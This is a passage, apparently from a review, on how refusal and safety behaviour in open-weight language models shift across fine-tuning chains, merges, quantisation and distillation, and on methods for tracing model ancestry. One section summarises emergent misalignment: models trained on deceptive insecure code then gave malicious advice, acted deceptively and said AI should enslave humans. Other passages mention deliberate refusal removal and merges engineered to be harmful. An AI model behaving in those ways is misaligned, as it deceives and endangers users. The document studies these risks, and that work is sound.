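Some of the gains came from refusing more requests of every kind. The Qwen tool-use model gained 18.5 points on safety, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by almost 30 points. A model that refused every request would have a perfect harmful compliance rate but would be useless. The instruction-following derivative of Llama-3.2-1B is a better example of a real gain, because it became safer by 6 points on general harms and by almost 12 on help with cyberattacks while refusing harmless requests about as often as its root did.

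The measurements are too weak, though, for a difference of two or three points between a derivative and its root to mean much. Three AI judges voted on each answer, and Han and Takahashi report that all three agreed on 22% of about 276,000 answers. With only two possible verdicts, three coin tosses would match 25% of the time. The majority vote still carries some information: when a fourth AI system checked 240 answers to one of the harmful-request tests, it agreed with the majority on 79%.

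Some verdicts were plainly wrong. The pruned coding model answered one harmful request with a string of punctuation marks, and the majority counted this as compliance. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes the same problem in its own experiments, where some fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers that no judge could reliably call safe or unsafe. A model that can no longer write coherent sentences may be rated dangerous or harmless depending on how the judge treats nonsense.

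The results for refusal removal are another reason for caution. The research that Toh and Jain review shows that people can deliberately remove a model's safeguards at little cost. Yet of the four derivatives whose makers tried to do this, only one lost more than two points on the safety score, and one gained almost four. Either three of the makers largely failed or the score doesn't capture much of what they changed. Han and Takahashi also gave every model the same opening instructions, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. The differences might be larger in an app that omits those instructions.

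The closest published comparison to model B is *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), which paired 14 medical fine-tunes with the general-purpose models they came from. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. Medical fine-tuning brought no significant overall safety benefit. That finding doesn't rule out small losses, and there was little safety to lose, since the median open-weight model in the wider study violated medical ethics in response to 73% of the instructions.

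The published derivatives therefore look much better than the worst laboratory models. One likely reason is that makers tend not to upload models whose general knowledge has been wrecked by harsh training. Adapters are also common, and they did less damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A less comforting reason is that the published models were less safe to begin with, so their safety had less room to decline. The four roots already complied with between 35% and 45% of harmful requests on Han and Takahashi's tests, whereas Guo and colleagues' models started at 6% or 7% on HEx-PHI.

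### Why harmless data can do damage

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which are not exclusive.

One explanation is that safety training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer. Each piece of text a model writes depends on the text before it, so an answer that begins "I'm sorry, but" will naturally continue as a refusal, even if the model has had little safety training. Safety training can therefore succeed by making such openings likely after harmful requests and changing little else. Fine-tuning on everyday instruction data then trains the model to open every answer helpfully. If that habit spreads to harmful requests, the model begins to comply, and the rest of the answer follows from what it learned in pretraining. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) sets out this account.

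Guo and colleagues tested the idea by forcing two damaged Llama models to begin each answer with an apology. Both had received extra refusal training before the harmless fine-tuning. Harmful compliance fell from 60% to 2% in one model and from 86% to 35% in the other. The weights were the same with and without the apology, so the models must still have had much of their ability to refuse. But the opening words aren't the whole explanation, because harmful compliance in the second model was still 35%.

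The researchers also examined the model's internal state as it chose its first word. In the fine-tuned model, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. When they transplanted the original model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model, refusing regained 97% of its original lead over complying. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next word, whatever happened earlier. Transplants at earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the damage lies late in the calculation.

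A related explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) made an early case for this by showing that small, targeted edits could break it. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusal is to changes in each block of weights. For a harmful request x and a refusal y, let g be the gradient of log p(y | x), which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the probability of the refusal. Averaging over N such requests gives the matrix

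F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

The eigenvalues of F measure how strongly refusal reacts to changes in different directions. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, a small change along its direction can have a large effect. Across all blocks, the largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions. The gap was widest near the end of the model, and in one of the last layers the shares were 72% and 22%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in one part of the final layer grew elevenfold for refusals and hardly at all for science. This would explain how a model can lose its refusals while keeping most of its knowledge.

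Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found a similar pattern in a model's internal states. As they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful requests activated the features associated with refusal less and less, and the features themselves shifted. But they used ten harmful training examples for this analysis, so it doesn't show that harmless data has the same effect.

Internal measurements of this kind have been poor predictors of safety loss in published derivatives. Han and Takahashi scored how closely the internal direction associated with refusal in each derivative matched the one in its root, with 1 meaning identical. The Qwen programming model scored 0.97 but lost 13 points of safety. Across the small models, the score was only weakly related to overall deterioration.

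The third explanation, called elasticity, is that almost any fine-tuning pulls a safety-trained model back towards its pretrained behaviour, much as a bent spring returns to its shape. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so its effects may be more firmly fixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this idea to Jiaming Ji and co-authors. If the pull were strong, ordinary derivatives should score close to the pretrained model. But the five Llama-3.2-1B derivatives that probably descend from the safety-trained root lost about one point, whereas full reversion would have lowered their scores by 17.

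Wang, Zhang and colleagues' own evidence also fits poorly with the idea that fine-tuning simply returns a model to its state before safety training. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on harmful examples and another on additional safety data, and recorded the direction in which each copy's weights moved. During the harmless Dolly training, the weights moved steadily in the harmful copy's direction and hardly at all along the safety copy's. A simple return should have moved them backwards along the safety direction. The test isn't conclusive, because that direction came from the additional safety training, not from Alibaba's original safety training.

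A fourth explanation, from Lei Hsiung and co-authors (2025), links safety loss to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the data used in safety training. If safety training taught the model to refuse when certain internal features are active, and similar new data activates the same features but teaches it to answer, the new training overwrites the old. Guo and colleagues tested a version of this idea by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights was least like that of harmful training. Its harmful compliance rate reached 53%, compared with 76% for 100 random examples. The choice of data therefore affects how much safety is lost, but even these examples did serious damage under those training settings.

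Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that how much safety training a model loses depends less on whether the data is harmful than on the change in behaviour it teaches. In their experiments with three Llama and Qwen models, ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage, but harmless data that taught the model to stop refusing in general did much more. They also note that content filters flag some examples in popular "harmless" datasets, so the damage attributed to harmless data in earlier experiments may have come from a few harmful entries.

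This account suggests that some well-intentioned fine-tuning projects are riskier than others. Doctors ask about overdoses, poisons and lethal doses, and a cautious root model may not answer them readily. A firm is right to train B to answer these questions, but the training may also make B refuse less often on other topics. Fine-tuning A on recipes would carry less of this risk. Nobody appears to have compared the two directly.

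### Emergent misalignment

Besides making a model refuse less, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad task. In *Emergent Misalignment: Narrow Finetuning Can Produce Broadly Misaligned LLMs* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security holes without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting models sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

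A control experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the examples matters. When the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The flawed code could be the same with or without that request, but the assistant was deceiving the user only when the user hadn't asked for insecure code. One interpretation is that the model learned something general about what kind of assistant it was supposed to be. Jeremiah Giordani (2025) instead treats the effect as an erosion of safety training, in which narrow fine-tuning disturbs internal features that many behaviours share.

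A refusal test can miss this problem. Betley and co-authors found that their models behaved differently from models trained to accept harmful requests. A derivative could keep a low harmful compliance rate and still volunteer dangerous advice in response to an innocent question. Han and Takahashi's tests would not have detected that behavior, so their results don't show whether it occurs in the coding models they tested. Most makers of derivatives don't intend to train on deceptive examples, and there is little evidence on how often such examples get into ordinary datasets by accident.

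### Why developers' own model families look steadier

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, seems to point the other way. It found that refusal behaviour was fairly stable within families such as Llama and Qwen. On OR-Bench, which includes both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each complied with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests. Three successive Qwen releases of about the same size complied with 4.3%, 0.3% and 0.2% of them.

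The evidence for stability is weaker than those figures suggest. The comparison included only a few releases from each family, and the results were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Unnecessary refusals also varied a good deal. On ToxiGen, a test about hateful statements, the three Llama models refused 7%, 17% and 9% of harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas emphasise the similar first and last figures, not the 17% in between.

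Even if the stability is real, it is little evidence of whether safety training survives third-party fine-tuning. Al Hasan and Biswas call successive releases "generations", but Meta trained Llama 3 as a new model, with its own safety training, rather than fine-tuning Llama 2. Stability within a model family shows that the developer has kept similar aims and methods from one release to the next.

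A model's safety can also change during the original developer's own training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found such changes between training stages of OLMo 3, a family of open models. But a developer who notices a change can add more safety training before release. The firm that made B usually doesn't have the original safety data or a reason to check for changes.

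The audit also includes a comparison closer to the situation of a derivative. DeepSeek made one of the audited models by training Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on answers from its own R1 model. On OR-Bench, DeepSeek's version complied with 16% of the harmful requests, while Alibaba's safety-trained version complied with none. Two models with the same ancestor, size and design can therefore differ widely in what they refuse, depending on who trained them last. The comparison doesn't show safety training being lost, because DeepSeek started from the model as it was before Alibaba's safety training.

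## What happens to safety over several generations, merges and compression?

Model D in the invented family is three generations from its root, and two of the three steps were a merge and a quantisation, so results for a single fine-tune provide little evidence about its safety. Few experiments have measured safety across two or more successive derivations. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, lists as an open question whether safeguards survive a long series of different updates. Two other studies from 2026 measured safety after every step of a chain. In each, a single team carried out all the steps, so neither study tested a lineage built by unrelated developers on Hugging Face.

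### Several fine-tunes in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, taught Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B three harmless tasks in turn, with 5,000 training examples each: completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They trained an adapter for each task, merged it permanently into the weights, and trained the next adapter on the result. They did this for all six orders, and at every step gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test. The table shows Llama's harmful compliance rate.

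| Order of tasks | Before | After first | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 5.8% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Code, science, German | 5.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| German, code, science | 5.8% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| German, science, code | 5.8% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, code, German | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Science, German, code | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
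| Average | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

Llama ended less safe than it began in every order of the three training tasks, but its final rate of harmful compliance ranged from 20% to 52%. On average, the first task did more damage than the other two combined. A task's effect also depended on which tasks came before it. Code training raised harmful compliance by 25 points when it came first, but lowered it by 14 points when it followed German and science.

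Mistral complied with 52% of the requests at the start and averaged 69% at the end. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, rose only from 2% to an average of 8.5%. Most of these figures come from a single training run, though three runs of one order gave similar final rates. Some of the caution Llama lost was excessive. It originally refused 72% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and about 12% by the end.

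The other study, *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on medicine, law, code, finance and science, in that order. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and finally 24.9. The score averages three measures: refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. Losing every refusal would lower it by at most 33 points, but it fell by 66, so at least half of the decline must have come from the other two measures.

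Guo, Wu and Yiu found that task order hardly mattered. They tried all six orders of the first three tasks, and the final scores ranged from 40.5 to 44.9. The two studies used different tasks and measures of safety, so it isn't clear why they disagree on this.

### Why the losses don't simply multiply

If each step in a lineage keeps 90% of some property, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, then 0.9ⁿ of it remains after n steps, or 59% after five. If model A refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, a descendant five generations later would refuse about 58. This is the same formula as for seed purity, with a much larger loss per generation.

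Neither study's results fit this pattern. Guo, Wu and Yiu's model kept 86% of its safety score after the first fine-tune. At that rate it would have kept 46% after five, but it kept only 27%. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, the share of harmful requests that Llama did not answer fell on average from 94% to 77% after the first task. At that rate it would have fallen to 51% after three, but it was still 67%. Extrapolating from the first step would have overestimated safety in the first study and underestimated it in the second.

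One reason is that different kinds of step have different effects. Rounding weights to eight bits may change almost nothing, while a harsh fine-tune can remove most refusals at once. The loss at each step also depends on earlier steps, as the code training shows. An early fine-tune may remove the refusals that were easiest to lose, leaving fewer for the next one to remove, or it may weaken the model so that the next one does more harm.

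A later developer can also restore safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated their chains, but mixed 500 extra examples into each task, most of them refusals of harmful requests, and penalized the model for drifting from the root model's outputs on those examples. Llama's final harmful compliance rate then averaged 1.1%, lower than the root's 5.8%. A formula in which every step keeps a fraction of the safety it received cannot produce that result. Nor can the number of steps since the root be used to judge a model's safety without knowing what each developer did.

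### Merging

A merged model has at least two parents, so there is no single baseline for measuring safety losses. The merging formula alone doesn't show how many of a parent's refusals the merged model will keep.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their pretrained versions in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the pretrained share grew, the score on a test of toxic text fell, then levelled off around the pretrained model's score. A merge can apparently lose most of what safety training added even when it keeps some of the weight changes from that training. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, which fits the view that safety training leaves such knowledge in place.

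The same work argues that a blend of this kind is always at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. That is plausible for a model and its own base, but blending the weights does not guarantee it. For merges in general, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns of unsafe behaviour that appears in neither parent. Attackers can also cause this deliberately. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that are safe individually but gave harmful responses up to 85% of the time once merged. Good safety test results for both parents therefore do not show that the merged model is safe.

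A merged model's behavior depends on the size of each parent's weight change as well as its share of the mix. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combined a fine-tune that refused everything with another that classified requests as harmful or harmless. The merged models kept refusing but largely lost the ability to classify. Refusal training had changed each layer four to five times as much as classification training had, so it dominated the merge. A tester who counted only refusals would have rated these models as very safe and missed the loss of classification ability.

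A heavily altered unsafe parent could presumably dominate a merge in the same way. *Asymmetric Collapse* also cites a 2024 finding by Hammoud and co-authors that one misaligned parent can compromise a merge of otherwise safe models.

Some researchers use merging to repair safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025), for example, merges selected layers of a fine-tuned model. Two simple merging methods gave similar results. A third, TIES, which trims and reconciles the parents' changes before adding them, sometimes made the model more harmful. Model C's safety therefore depends on the merging method as well as the parents. C is also a harder case than most of these, because B and X share no ancestor.

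### Quantisation

Quantisation, which compresses a model by rounding its weights, can weaken refusal of harmful requests without lowering text quality. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 compressed copies of six small models. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least ten points. In the worst case, a copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by eight.

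The method made a large difference. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular four-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round. In copies with five to eight bits in GGUF, a common format for running models on laptops, the refusal rate changed by less than three points. Kadadekar also found that the neurons that react most strongly to harmful requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. But this was true across the AWQ and GPTQ copies generally, so it didn't distinguish the dangerous ones.

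A four-bit copy can also refuse more than its original. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small models 400 prompts designed to trick them into misbehaving. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of them at full precision and 35% at four bits. The four-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Four-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for more requests than its original did (24% compared with 18%), but only when Kaya forced its answers to begin with a few words of compliance. The third model showed no significant change.

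Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, which kept their sizes the same, had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the effect on refusal, and scaling the errors changed it roughly in proportion. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, and the number of bits did not reliably predict it. A widely used four-bit GGUF recipe did not shift refusal in either Llama or Qwen.

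So for model D, a test of one four-bit copy of C would not cover another person's four-bit copy. Testers also need to compare overall rates rather than single answers, because the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts changed even in eight-bit copies, whose overall rates hardly moved.

Developers can use quantisation, like merging, to improve safety. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts the quantisation process to restore safety after fine-tuning, and reduced the average harmful score to 7.6%, about five percentage points lower than the strongest alternative.

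### Distillation

In distillation, developers often fine-tune an existing safety-trained model on a teacher model's answers. The resulting student can be less safe than either the original model or the teacher.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three models safer by training them on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 5.0% before training to 21.6% afterwards, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which was not statistically significant.

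The teacher's replies were probably part of the problem. An AI judge classed a third of them as borderline. These included careful discussions of sensitive subjects, which are harder to copy than a plain refusal. The student may have learned to engage with such subjects without learning to handle them as carefully. When Zhang and colleagues removed the borderline replies, the damage shrank and in some cases reversed.

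Distilling harmless tasks can also weaken a student's refusals, according to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026). Among other safety properties, some may improve while others worsen. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared ordinary chat models with models distilled from a reasoning teacher. The distilled models agreed with stereotypes in 10.5% of cases on one test, compared with 4.9% for the chat models, but they leaked information 50% of the time in one privacy test, compared with 97% for the chat models. It would be hard to say whether such a student had kept its safety without specifying which property was meant.

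### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and co-authors described a stranger way for traits to pass between models, which they called subliminal learning. According to summaries in later papers, the researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, and may fail when their starting models are quite different.

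König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tried something similar with safety. They suppressed a teacher's internal refusal signal, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student on the answers. A control student learned from the normal teacher's answers to the same prompts. They then measured how much of the teacher's loss reached the student:

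transfer = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate)

With Qwen2.5-7B, the altered teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and the normal teacher with 4%, a gap of 88 points. The student complied with 60% and the control with 6%, a gap of 54 points, so the transfer was 54/88, or 61%. With Llama-2-7B, transfer reached 32%. Llama also seemed to have a threshold, since a teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with only 5%.

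These answers were ordinary prose, which can convey more information than a list of numbers. A teacher model that never refuses may begin even harmless answers in a more eager tone, and a student model could learn that tone from the text in the usual way. The experiment therefore shows that checking training data for harmful content is not enough, but it is weaker evidence for a hidden signal. König and colleagues tested only one round and say nobody knows whether the effect builds up over several.

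Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the original effect is robust. In their experiments it appeared only with adapters of a suitable rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the opening instructions. One Qwen student named wolves 50% of the time with the same instructions as in training, and 13% of the time with none, close to its original 9%. These results make accidental transfer through a long lineage less likely, but it is still possible because adapters are common and many users keep a model's default instructions.

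### What a census of model families can show

Laboratory chains don't show how models change across the families people actually build. Laufer and colleagues traced such families among 1.86 million Hugging Face models using the tags in which uploaders name a model's parent, so undeclared relationships are missing. Some chains were nearly 40 generations long, but many branches stopped early. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives, yet only two of its 18 immediate children had children of their own.

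To measure resemblance, the researchers treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as a rough equivalent of DNA. They counted the terms in the metadata, gave rarer terms more weight and compared pairs of fine-tunes. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings (two fine-tunes of the same parent) were on average more alike than parent and child.

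Random copying errors would not explain why sibling models are more similar to each other than to their parent. Each child would differ from the parent in its own way, so two children would differ from each other even more. Siblings can be closer only if they tend to change in the same ways. For example, a parent might list ten languages while both children list only English.

Laufer and colleagues call such change "directed", meaning that when a trait changes between parent and child, it mostly changes in one direction. The task label changed in 23% of parent-child pairs, and 95% of those changes followed a single fixed ordering of the tasks. Licences also drifted in a consistent direction.

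The census recorded what uploaders and their software wrote about the models. It didn't measure safety, because nobody tested the models with harmful requests. But it does raise the question of whether safety changes randomly between generations or mostly in one direction. Random gains and losses would partly cancel over a long lineage, whereas consistent ones would add up. All 18 of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's unprotected chains, six for each of three models, ended less safe than they began, which suggests that the changes mostly reduce safety. Han and Takahashi's results for published derivatives were more mixed, with 12 losses and seven gains.

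Gong and colleagues point out that several descendants of a model can fail in similar ways without having inherited a weakness from it. The makers might all have used the same popular dataset.

### Slow drift in seed, sudden change in models

Seed drifts slowly and mostly by accident, because growers want each harvest to match the seed they sowed. At the 0.2% contamination rate used earlier, seed keeps 99% of its purity after five generations, compared with 59% in the example above. People who fine-tune a model, by contrast, want it to behave differently from its parent. Lost refusals are often a side effect of that change, and one round of fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals.

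The number of generations between a model and its ancestor isn't enough to predict how often the model will refuse harmful requests. Llama complied with 20% of harmful requests after three fine-tunes in one order and 52% after the same fine-tunes in another. Seed certifiers can set a purity limit for each generation because they know roughly how much contamination to expect, but there is no comparable figure for models.

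## Can a model's ancestry be established when nobody declares it?

Working out how a model's lineage has affected its safety requires knowing the lineage, which most uploaders don't declare. Plant breeders face a legal version of this problem. A breeder can change one trait in a competitor's protected wheat and sell the result as a new variety. The 1991 Act of the UPOV Convention, the main international treaty on breeders' rights, therefore extends the first breeder's rights to any "essentially derived" variety.

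### When one variety counts as derived from another

The treaty sets three conditions. The new variety must be predominantly derived from the initial variety and keep the essential characteristics that come from the initial variety's genes. It must be clearly distinguishable from the initial variety. It must match the initial variety in those essential characteristics, except for differences caused by the derivation.

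UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023) offer non-binding guidance on what this means. A variety with a single parent, such as a mutant or a gene-edited plant, automatically counts as predominantly derived. A variety with two or more parents counts only if it retains almost the whole genome of one of them, for example because the breeder repeatedly crossed the offspring back to that parent. UPOV suggests that each crop might have its own threshold of genetic similarity for these cases. The chain of derivation can be any length, so variety Z can be essentially derived from variety A through all the varieties in between.

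High similarity alone doesn't prove descent. Two offspring of the same cross can be very similar even though neither descends from the other. Breeders working separately from a common stock towards the same kind of plant can also produce similar varieties, a process UPOV calls convergent breeding.

These rules fit the invented model family fairly well. B has one parent, so it is derived from A no matter how much the fine-tuning changed it, and D is likewise derived from C. C has two parents, but UPOV allows a variety only one initial variety, so an even merge of B and X might have none. Anyone tracing safety would still want to know about both parents. Two fine-tunes of A resemble offspring of the same cross, and two companies that train models from scratch on much the same web text resemble convergent breeders.

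Convergence is less of a problem for models than for plants, at least for tests that compare weights. Breeders draw on a common stock of genes, so separately bred varieties can share much of their DNA. Developers who train from scratch start from random numbers, and two models trained this way have almost unrelated weights. Their answers can still be very similar, so convergence remains a serious problem for tests that use only answers.

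### Comparing the weights

A similarity score means little without scores for unrelated models to compare it with, as a public dispute showed. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They measured how widely the weights varied in each layer's attention matrices, which gave each model a curve from its first layer to its last. The two curves had a correlation of 0.927. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about this figure for days until they saw it beside the scores for unrelated pairs, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, the analysis disappeared from its public repository, and no neutral party could rerun it.

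Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, combines this measure with three others and shows each score beside the range for unrelated models. It compares a sample of individual weights, the small vectors that rescale signals between layers, and the singular values of some matrices, which summarise how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs. The tool reads the same positions in every model, so it needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file and takes about two minutes. It reports a match if the estimated probability is at least 90%, and an inconclusive result if it is between 50% and 90%.

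The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merge. Let y be the sampled weights of the merged model, x₀ those of the shared base, and x₁ and x₂ those of two suspected parents. The tool looks for the proportions β₁ and β₂ that best satisfy

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀)

This reverses the task arithmetic formula. Subtracting the base matters because two fine-tunes of one base have nearly identical weights, so many different proportions would fit the raw weights about equally well. Separate fine-tuning runs change the weights in nearly unrelated ways, so the proportions are much easier to determine from those changes. For one merge with a published recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions to within 0.011.

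It is harder to tell whether a model is a merge at all, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little. On a scale where an exact merge scores nearly 1, an ordinary fine-tune scores about 0.25 and a merge that was later fine-tuned scores about 0.4, so the tool's cut-off of 0.3 leaves little room for error. The tool also needs the right candidate parents, and it rejects merges that change the number of layers, so it might be unable to analyse C if the hobbyist made C by stacking layers from B and X.

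### Ruling out coincidence

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison of weights into a formal statistical test. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the two models began from independent random weights. The p-value is the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the observed one if that assumption is true.

Retraining a large model thousands of times to measure how much resemblance arises by chance would be too expensive. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by using a symmetry in how models are built. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small components whose order doesn't affect the model's output. If the random starting weights had put these units in a different order, the same training would have produced the same model with its units reordered. Every reordered copy of the finished model was therefore as likely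 to be produced as the original.

The tester measures how closely the two models resemble each other, then repeats the measurement with T randomly reordered copies of one of them. If k of the copies resemble the other model at least as closely as the original does, then

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

If the models are independent, the original order is no more likely to fit well than a random one, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. If one model descends from the other, the original order fits far better than any random one. With 99 randomly reordered copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100.

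A faster version of the test gives much smaller p-values. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, each unit tends to pair with the unit in the same position, while in independent models the pairing is random. The tester can calculate a p-value for each layer directly from how well the two orders agree, then combine the results from all the layers.

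This test still detected the link between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens (fragments of text). It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a control to test whether similar training alone makes two models' weights look related. They trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The weights did not look related. Across four stages of training and four versions of the test, the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable among that many results.

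The standard test requires both models to have the same design. A second version works across different designs and can locate shared parts. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers Meta had taken from Llama-3.1-8B to build the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Its p-values aren't guaranteed to be exact, but on 141 independent pairs they were distributed much as exact p-values would be. Neither version shows which model came first, and two fine-tunes of the same parent fail the independence test just as a parent and child do.

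### From pairs to family trees

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) defined the larger task of reconstructing whole families from weights alone, as a set of trees with arrows from parent to child. Similar weights suggest which models are closely related, but the distance between two models is the same in both directions, so working out which is the parent takes further evidence. A tree also gives each model only one parent. Bin Adil and Aamir note that two leading projects of this kind both list undocumented merges and distillation as unsolved problems.

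In January 2026, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, proposed a test for direct parentage. It constructs an extra model to represent what fine-tuning changed. If θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the supposed parent and child, and θ₀ is the parent's own starting point, the extra model's weights are

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

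The idea is that the knowledge the child retains and the knowledge in the extra model should add up to the parent's knowledge. For language models, Shang and colleagues collected five answers to each of 300 prompts and converted them into vectors. They then trained a small network on known families to combine the child's vector with the extra model's and compare the result with the parent's. They also offer a theorem to explain why only true descendants should pass this test, but the measured error rates are better evidence because the theorem's proof largely assumes that unrelated models cannot satisfy the equation.

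In Shang and colleagues' tests on small image classifiers, ancestry became steadily harder to detect with each generation, whereas safety moved erratically in the fine-tuning chains described earlier. Similarity scores clustered between 0.83 and 0.88 for a parent and child, 0.54 and 0.57 for a grandparent and grandchild, and 0.39 and 0.45 for models one generation further apart. Unrelated pairs mostly scored below 0.2. The researchers had no suitable grandparent pairs for language models and used siblings instead, so it is less clear that language models would show the same steady decline.

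### When only the answers are visible

All of these methods need the suspect model's weights. A patient using the health app that runs D sees only its answers, and an outside auditor may see nothing more.

Comparing two models' answers alone is an unreliable test of whether one was made from the other. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a programming model made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two independently trained models did. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses unrelated models as controls to allow for coincidental agreement. The tester measures how often the suspect model's answers match those of its supposed parent, then checks whether the unrelated models match it nearly as often.

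Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes. The method is named after a practice in manuscript studies, where scholars compare inherited variants to infer which texts were copied from which. The tester gives the root model 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 that it gets wrong firmly and consistently, with a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. The suspected descendant then answers the same 40. In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B's safety-trained version gave the root's answer to 39 of them, while a separately trained Qwen3 model gave it to 10. The tester needs the root's internal scores for each option, but only ordinary text from the suspected descendant.

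A third method uses the order of the root's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that language models memorize recent training text slightly better than older text. If the root's developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should not give the later examples higher probability. The test measures the rank correlation between the probability that the suspect gives each training example and the example's position in the root's training. The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but thousands of examples can make it very strong statistical evidence.

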